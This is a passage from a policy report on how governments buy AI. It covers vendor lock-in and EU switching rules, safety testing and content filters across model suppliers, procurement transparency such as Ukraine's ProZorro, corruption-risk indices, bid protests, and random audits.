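It is hard to tell how closely agencies follow the memo, because GAO reviewed contracts and policies from before the compliance deadline. GAO found that the agencies weren't ready to share contract language through the repository OMB had told GSA to build. HHS's October 2026 plan to buy Claude without competition suggests that the habits the memo targets persist.

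The aim of preventing lock-in, at least, has support in both parties. The Biden administration's 2024 memo, which M-25-22 replaced and which is recorded in AGORA's *OMB Requirements for AI Acquisition in Government* (2024), also told agencies to prevent it. The earlier memo went further on safety in one respect, giving agencies until December 2024 to bring existing contracts for AI that affects people's rights or safety into line with risk rules.

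### Switching rules in Europe

The EU's Data Act, which began to apply in September 2025, requires cloud providers to let any customer in the EU, including a public body, switch to another provider. The customer can give two months' notice and must normally be able to move within 30 days after that. A provider that shows this is not technically feasible can take up to seven months. Providers may charge no more than their costs for the move, and from January 12, 2027, they may not charge at all.

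The Act covers hosted software, so it should reach many AI services. Customers can take the data they put in and the data their use creates, but suppliers can withhold their own intellectual property and trade secrets. A customer should therefore be able to take its prompts, files and logs, but a supplier could probably refuse to hand over a custom-trained model. Suppliers may still charge a penalty for ending a fixed-term contract early. They may also pass on the cost of transferring data for a customer who uses two clouds at once, so the Act makes leaving a supplier cheaper than keeping two.

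Services built largely for one customer are exempt from several of these duties, and many government systems are built this way. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed lighter rules for a wider group of customized services under contracts signed by September 12, 2025. The change would help the suppliers that governments find hardest to leave.

The Commission has also started to revise the EU's 2014 procurement directives. Under the current directive, a buyer may add work to an existing contract without competition when changing suppliers would cause interoperability problems and serious inconvenience. Each addition can be worth up to half the value of the original contract. A tighter limit would reduce lock-in more than most new duties would. The Commission has also consulted on a preference for European suppliers in strategic sectors. This could reduce dependence on American companies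 but would leave a buyer with fewer alternatives if its European supplier performed poorly.

### Replacement and safety

GSA's clause lets an agency suspend a model that fails a test. An agency that can't work without the model will hesitate to suspend it, and the supplier knows this. A second supplier, portable data and practice at switching all make the threat of suspension believable. The agency can also use the logs it keeps for switching as its safety test.

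Some of the designs make safety harder to ensure, because each new version of each model needs its own tests. If testing a version costs $200,000 and each supplier releases four versions a year, testing costs $800,000 a year with one supplier and $3.2 million with four. GSA can spread part of this cost across agencies by testing once for all of them, but its general tests can't measure how often a model wrongly refuses claims in a particular state.

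Switching models through a common layer can also unintentionally change the safeguards. On the USAi interface, requests to OpenAI and xAI models pass through an automatic filter for hate, self-harm, sexual and violent content. For Google, Anthropic and Meta models, GSA adds no filter beyond the supplier's own, and it makes the agency building the application fully responsible for safety. A programmer who replaced an OpenAI model with Google's would lose the automatic filter, perhaps without noticing. An agency can avoid this by running its own filter on every model.

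A buyer that can replace its supplier has more bargaining power, but it may not use that power to make AI systems safer. It can demand better testing from every supplier, or it can choose the one that asks the fewest questions about how its system will be used. In its dispute with Anthropic over usage restrictions, the Pentagon could drop the company because other suppliers were available.

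## Publication, protests and audits

Officials who favor a supplier don't want to replace it, even if the contract makes switching easy, so someone outside the office has to notice the favoritism. Reporters and rival suppliers can read what the agency publishes, losing bidders can challenge the award, and auditors can examine the files. These checks all depend on records, and agencies often keep poor records when they buy AI.

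### What agencies publish

US agencies enter their contracts in a public database that shows the supplier, the money committed and, if the agency skipped open competition, which exception it used. According to the Congressional Research Service, an agency that wants a particular brand has to post its written justification with the invitation to bid, so rivals have time to object. Other justifications normally appear after the award and have to stay online for only 30 days, so the document may be gone when the contract comes up for renewal three years later.

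Published procurement records can reveal favoritism. If an agency writes that only one model can read handwritten forms, a company whose model can also read them can publicly dispute the claim. If two agencies pay very different prices for the same license, a reporter can ask them why.

Much of the information that would reveal favoritism in an AI purchase is never published. GSA gives no price per token for its 2026 discounts, and the $1 offers of 2025 mostly did not set renewal prices. The Pentagon did not have to post justifications for the "other transaction" agreements it signed with four AI companies that year. Where a justification is posted, officials must remove anything exempt from disclosure under the freedom of information law, including classified material, so orders for classified AI may leave almost no public trace.

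AI included in a larger contract is the hardest to find. Someone searching contract descriptions for "AI" would miss the chatbot that came with GSA's building maintenance software. When a supplier adds AI through a software update, there may be no new contract to search for.

### Ukraine's open contracting system

Since August 2016, Ukraine's public bodies have had to buy through ProZorro, an online system that publishes the buyer's estimate, every bidder, the final price and any complaints as data anyone can download. Major purchases go through an electronic auction by default. The system cost about €4.7 million from 2014 to 2017. The share of procurement value that Ukraine awarded competitively rose from 25 percent in 2015 to 70 percent in 2017, according to the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, though the older records cover only large contracts.

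Kovalchuk, Kenny and Snyder (2019), in *Examining the Impact of E-Procurement in Ukraine*, compared about 77,000 tenders from before and after Ukraine adopted the ProZorro e-procurement system. They had to leave out small purchases, which were not properly recorded before ProZorro, and study only large ones that were already competitive. Under ProZorro, final prices were lower by about 3.5 to 5 percent of the buyer's estimate, and buyers signed contracts five or six days sooner. The number of bidders did not clearly rise once the economists controlled for the buyer and the type of goods.

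Transparency may not account for all of the improvement, because the same reforms banned awards above the buyer's estimate and tightened the deadlines. When Kovalchuk and colleagues kept only contracts priced below the estimate in both periods, the price effect was no longer statistically significant. However, these were the contracts where publication had the least to change.

The EBRD's *The Impact of the Prozorro Procurement System on the Ukrainian Economy* credits the system with saving more than $8.7 billion and reports that the number of firms bidding grew from 14,000 in 2014 to 140,000 in 2024. These figures need caution, partly because the EBRD, a European development bank, helped with the reform. Some of the growth in bidders probably comes from small purchases that had gone unrecorded. Earlier ProZorro savings figures measured the gap between a buyer's estimate and the price. If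 this one does too, high estimates would make the savings look larger than they were.

Open data is also useful only if people read it. Open Contracting Partnership's *Ukraine* reports that a monitoring network called Dozorro had found violations in more than 33,000 tenders by December 2020 and had helped fix 8,646 by the middle of that year. The partnership promotes open contracting, so it has an interest in showing that monitors find many violations, but the number fixed suggests that most stayed uncorrected.

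For an AI license, a system like ProZorro would show who bid and at what price, but not that the specification described one company's product. To notice this, a monitor would have to read the requirements and know the market well enough to recognize the product.

### Warning-sign statistics

Nobody can read every tender, so researchers use data to pick out the suspicious ones. Mihály Fazekas, who co-wrote the Bulgarian study of political ties, developed a Corruption Risk Index with several colleagues. Each contract gets a score from 0 to 1 on a set of warning signs, and the index is their average:

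index = sum of the scores ÷ number of warning signs

The set of warning signs varies with the data a country publishes. It often includes a single bid, a short bidding deadline, no published call for bids, and the share of the buyer's spending that went to the winner. Fazekas and his colleagues tested whether signs such as a short deadline were associated with single bidding and repeat winners, and used the data to decide what counted as short.

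In the first of three hypothetical purchases, an official wants a particular firm to win a tender for software that reads benefit claims. The official gives bidders ten days, and only that firm bids. In the second, a small health agency seeks AI that detects a rare disease on scans and keeps the tender open for 40 days. Only one company has medical approval for such a product, and the purchase is by far the agency's largest of the year. The third is an ordinary order of laptops that draws six bids.

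| Warning sign | Claims software | Scan reader | Laptops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only one bid | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Short time to bid | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| No published call | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Winner's share of the buyer's spending | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Index | 0.575 | 0.475 | 0.025 |

The honest purchase of the scan reader scores nearly as badly as the rigged one. Specialist AI often has few suppliers, and an agency that buys little else will spend most of its money with one of them. The US technology contracts in Kang and Miller's data received an average of 1.6 bids, mostly for innocent reasons. A fairer test compares the scan reader purchase with other agencies' purchases of medical AI. If those average 0.45, a score of 0.475 is unremarkable, but there may be too few of them to give a reliable average.

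The official in the first case could also manipulate the index by keeping the tender open for 40 days and having a friendly firm submit a second bid that has no chance of winning. Only the 0.3 would then remain, and the index would fall to 0.075, nearly as low as for the laptops.

Some evidence suggests that the signs work in practice. *Testing Corruption Indicators* (Tóth, Hajdu and Vida, 2023) examined 214 Hungarian contracts for hospital imaging equipment from a cartel case that the competition authority opened in 2016. These contracts were significantly more likely than comparable ones to have a single bid, and less likely to have more than three. Another suggested sign, a suspiciously round price, gave weaker results. The test covers one cartel, and some of the comparison contracts may have been rigged too.

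Statistics did not uncover that cartel, though. A journalist who investigated the case told Tóth and colleagues that the organizers had invited a company to join and that its head reported them instead. An index can help an investigator decide where to look first, but a case may still start with a tip from inside the market.

### Who can challenge an award

A rival bidder has the knowledge and the motive to object, and a formal challenge called a bid protest can give its lawyers access to records that the agency doesn't publish. In the United States a firm can protest to the agency itself, to GAO or to the Court of Federal Claims. A timely protest to the agency or GAO generally stops the agency from awarding the contract or starting the work. In court the firm must persuade a judge to order a halt, which is slower, more expensive and less likely to succeed.

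The Government Accountability Office (GAO) normally decides bid protests within 100 days. Its decisions don't bind agencies, but agencies usually comply, and GAO reported in November 2026 that they had fully followed every recommendation it made in fiscal 2026. A 43-day government shutdown that began in October 2025 delayed 249 cases, and GAO extended their deadlines to match.

GAO received 1,688 cases in fiscal 2025 (GAO, 2025). It ruled on the merits in 380 and upheld the protest in 53 of those, or 14 percent. But 52 percent of protesters got some form of relief, because agencies often back down before GAO rules. The Defense Intelligence Agency did so four days after Palantir protested in July 2026. Agencies don't have to say why they give in, and an agency may find it quicker to redo an evaluation than to defend it, so the 52 percent isn't the share of awards that were wrong.

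Protests can catch something close to favoritism. Law360's *The 5 Most Important Bid Protest Decisions of 2025* (2026) describes a contract for accounting services at the Federal Election Commission. The winner already supplied the commission with staff, one of whom directly supported the official who chose the winner. The commission said it had considered the conflict and set up barriers, but it produced no analysis when GAO asked for documents. GAO upheld the protest in November 2025. An AI company whose engineers work inside an agency while the company bids for the next contract would raise the same question about a conflict of interest.

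GAO and the court review whether the agency acted reasonably, followed the law and kept to its own announced criteria. They don't decide which product is better. This kind of review works well when an evaluator ignored a criterion or can't explain a score, but it does little to help a firm that believes its model is more accurate and has no test results in the record to show it.

The law also allows protests only from firms that have bid or would bid and that stand to lose money directly. A reporter can't protest, and neither can a person whose benefits the software stops. A company that would have supplied only part of the work usually can't either, which is why GAO dismissed Ask Sage's protests against the ChatGPT and Claude offers.

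A company that could supply AI for only part of a government contract may be unable to protest. In 2021 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite imagery, hired the contractor CACI to build a store for visual data and a computer vision system to classify images. Percipient.ai sold a commercial computer vision product but didn't bid because it could not meet all the requirements of the larger contract. It hoped to become a subcontractor, but CACI chose to develop its own system. Percipient then argued that the agency had ignored the legal preference for commercial products. An appeals court panel allowed the case to proceed in 2024, but the full court reversed the decision in August 2025, ruling that only an actual or prospective bidder may protest. Percipient asked the Supreme Court to review the ruling.

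An agency that wants to shield a favored AI product from challenge could buy it through a large contractor, because the AI company's competitors would probably have no right to protest and the contractor's own rivals might not care which model it uses.

### Why trials of AI are hard to challenge

Even direct competitors have few ways to challenge other transaction agreements, the Pentagon's usual route for AI prototypes. GAO doesn't review who wins them, and considers only complaints made before the award that the agency should have used an ordinary contract. *Seeking Connection (to a Procurement or Proposed Procurement)* (Solosky and McCarty, 2025) describes a helicopter maker that lost at GAO on this ground and then went to a federal court in Arizona, which also refused to hear the case.

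The U.S. Court of Federal Claims can hear a protest only if the protest is connected with a procurement. In 2022, one of its judges accepted a case about a single prototype generator for servicing helicopters because a successful prototype could lead to an order for 150 more without competition. In *Raytheon Co. v. United States* in February 2025, another judge called the court the "de facto forum" for these disputes and wrote that billions in annual spending "cannot evade judicial scrutiny".

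Four months later, a third decision narrowed firms' access to the courts. The software firm Telesto had lost an Army prototype competition that left Accenture as the only finalist. The judge held that a firm can usually challenge the initial decision to use this kind of agreement, and can also sue once the agency decides to buy the finished product. In between, there is "an effective jurisdictional blackout", and no court reviews how officials judged the prototypes. Law360's account comes from lawyers who represented Accenture, but Solosky and McCarty read the ruling the same way.

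The blackout would cover the stage of an AI trial when favoritism is easiest, as officials choose the tasks, watch the demonstrations and decide who goes on to the next round. A rival that drops out then would have to wait until the production contract to protest, by which time staff may have used the winner's product for a year. It might still win on a point of law, such as the agency's failure to include the kind of nontraditional supplier the law requires, but not on the quality of the trial.

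### Do protests delay urgent purchases?

Officials reasonably complain that protests cause delay. Amazon's lawsuit froze the Pentagon's JEDI cloud contract for 17 months before the department canceled the contract. GAO can take up to 100 days to decide a protest, which would add almost a third to the 322 days that a high-value competitive Pentagon purchase takes on average. In AI, that may be long enough for a new model to replace the one under dispute.

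Delays from bid protests are limited. GAO's *Bid Protests* (2025) found that filings fell by about 32 percent over ten years. An agency can also override the automatic halt if it shows urgent and compelling circumstances. About half of protesters get some relief, so some of the delay goes toward correcting purchases, though how much is unknown.

Continuing a procurement while a protest is pending can cost more than waiting. The Air Force required bidders to offer satellite terminals that already had a military certification, then chose a firm whose modified terminal lacked it, at about $180 million. A rival had offered certified terminals for about $300 million, and told GAO it would have proposed a different, more capable terminal if it had known that certification could wait. GAO upheld the protest in December 2024 and recommended that the Air Force judge the bids again or rewrite the requirement.

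The rival had filed its protest too late to trigger the automatic halt, so work continued while the protest was pending. The Air Force then declined to reopen the purchase, citing cost, delay and national security. GAO pointed out that the agency had made the delay worse by waiting more than a month to object. The case didn't involve AI, but an agency buying AI could easily do the same by requiring a security authorization in the tender and then waiving the requirement for one bidder that lacks it.

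In response to the complaints about delay, Congress included a "loser pays" provision for some unsuccessful protesters in the 2026 defense authorization act. *Bid protest system working as intended, GAO data shows* (Washington Technology, 2025), by three Covington & Burling lawyers, argues that GAO's figures show no wave of frivolous protests. Lawyers earn money from protests, but the falling number of filings supports their argument.

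A penalty would affect small AI firms the most. Suppose a firm expects $600,000 in profit from a contract and has a one-in-six chance of eventually winning it through a protest. The protest is worth $100,000 to the firm, so the firm will file if its lawyers charge $80,000. If the firm also faces a 50 percent chance of paying a $60,000 penalty, the expected cost rises to $110,000 and it won't file. The same penalty would do little to deter a firm with $50 million in profit at stake.

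### Audits by lottery

Auditors can examine a contract even when no rival bidder is willing or legally able to protest it. From 2003, Brazil's federal government chose municipalities by public lottery, audited their spending of federal money, and published the reports. Because selection was random, Eric Avis, Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan could compare places that had been audited before with places facing their first audit. In *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (2018), they found that a past audit reduced later corruption by 8 percent and raised the chance of legal action by 20 percent. Based on their model, they attribute most of the reduction to officials' fear of consequences other than losing an election, such as prosecution.

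An 8 percent fall is useful but modest, and the study measures only the corruption that auditors can find. If mayors learned to hide it better, the true effect would be smaller. Still, the result fits Baránek and Titl's finding that political ties raised Czech prices less when European Union co-funding brought extra oversight.

Officials also change how they buy in response to what auditors check. In *Distortion by Audit* (2024), Maria Paula Gerardino, Stephan Litschig and Dina Pomeranz found that Chilean public bodies used auctions less and direct contracts more after an audit. Auctions have more rules to break, so auditors had more to criticize. An audit office that checks AI tenders in detail but barely looks at other transaction agreements would give officials a similar reason to avoid tenders.

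If US auditors randomly selected one in twenty of the 1,743 AI contracts in the Brookings data, they would audit 87. Most of these would be small, since a few large contracts account for most of the value. Auditors could always examine the largest contracts and select from the rest at random.

### What an auditor needs from an AI system

An audit of an AI purchase would need to examine the system itself, because receipts would not show whether it works. In Benjamin Olken's study of Indonesian village roads, *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), engineers dug samples out of the finished roads and estimated how much material the builders had used. The share of spending that went missing was about 8 percentage points lower in villages where officials knew an audit was certain than in villages where the chance of one was 4 percent.

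Auditors can check an AI system by rerunning past cases, roughly as they would check a road by testing a sample of it. This requires the same version of the model, the agency's instructions to it, and logs of its inputs and outputs. The supplier may have retired that version before the audit, leaving only the logs. The auditor also needs correct answers for those cases, and staff who can produce them without help from the supplier's engineers.

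A random sample may miss rare cases like those in Tennessee's Medicaid system. Suppose a benefits system wrongly refuses everyone in a category that makes up 1 percent of claims. An auditor who draws 200 claims at random has about a 13 percent chance of drawing none from that category, and on average will draw only two. Drawing 50 claims from each category would reveal the fault.

To look for favoritism, the auditor also needs records of how the agency chose the winner. These include the test tasks and the date officials set them, every evaluator's score before and after any discussion, and the losing bidders' results. If the agency kept the losing bidders' answers, the auditor can mark them again without knowing which company wrote which, but with only the final scores, the auditor can check only the arithmetic.

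Auditors also need a right of access to suppliers. GSA's AI clause gives the government a right to test only language models. A state auditor examining rule-based benefits software depends on whatever access rights the state wrote into its own contract, possibly many years ago.
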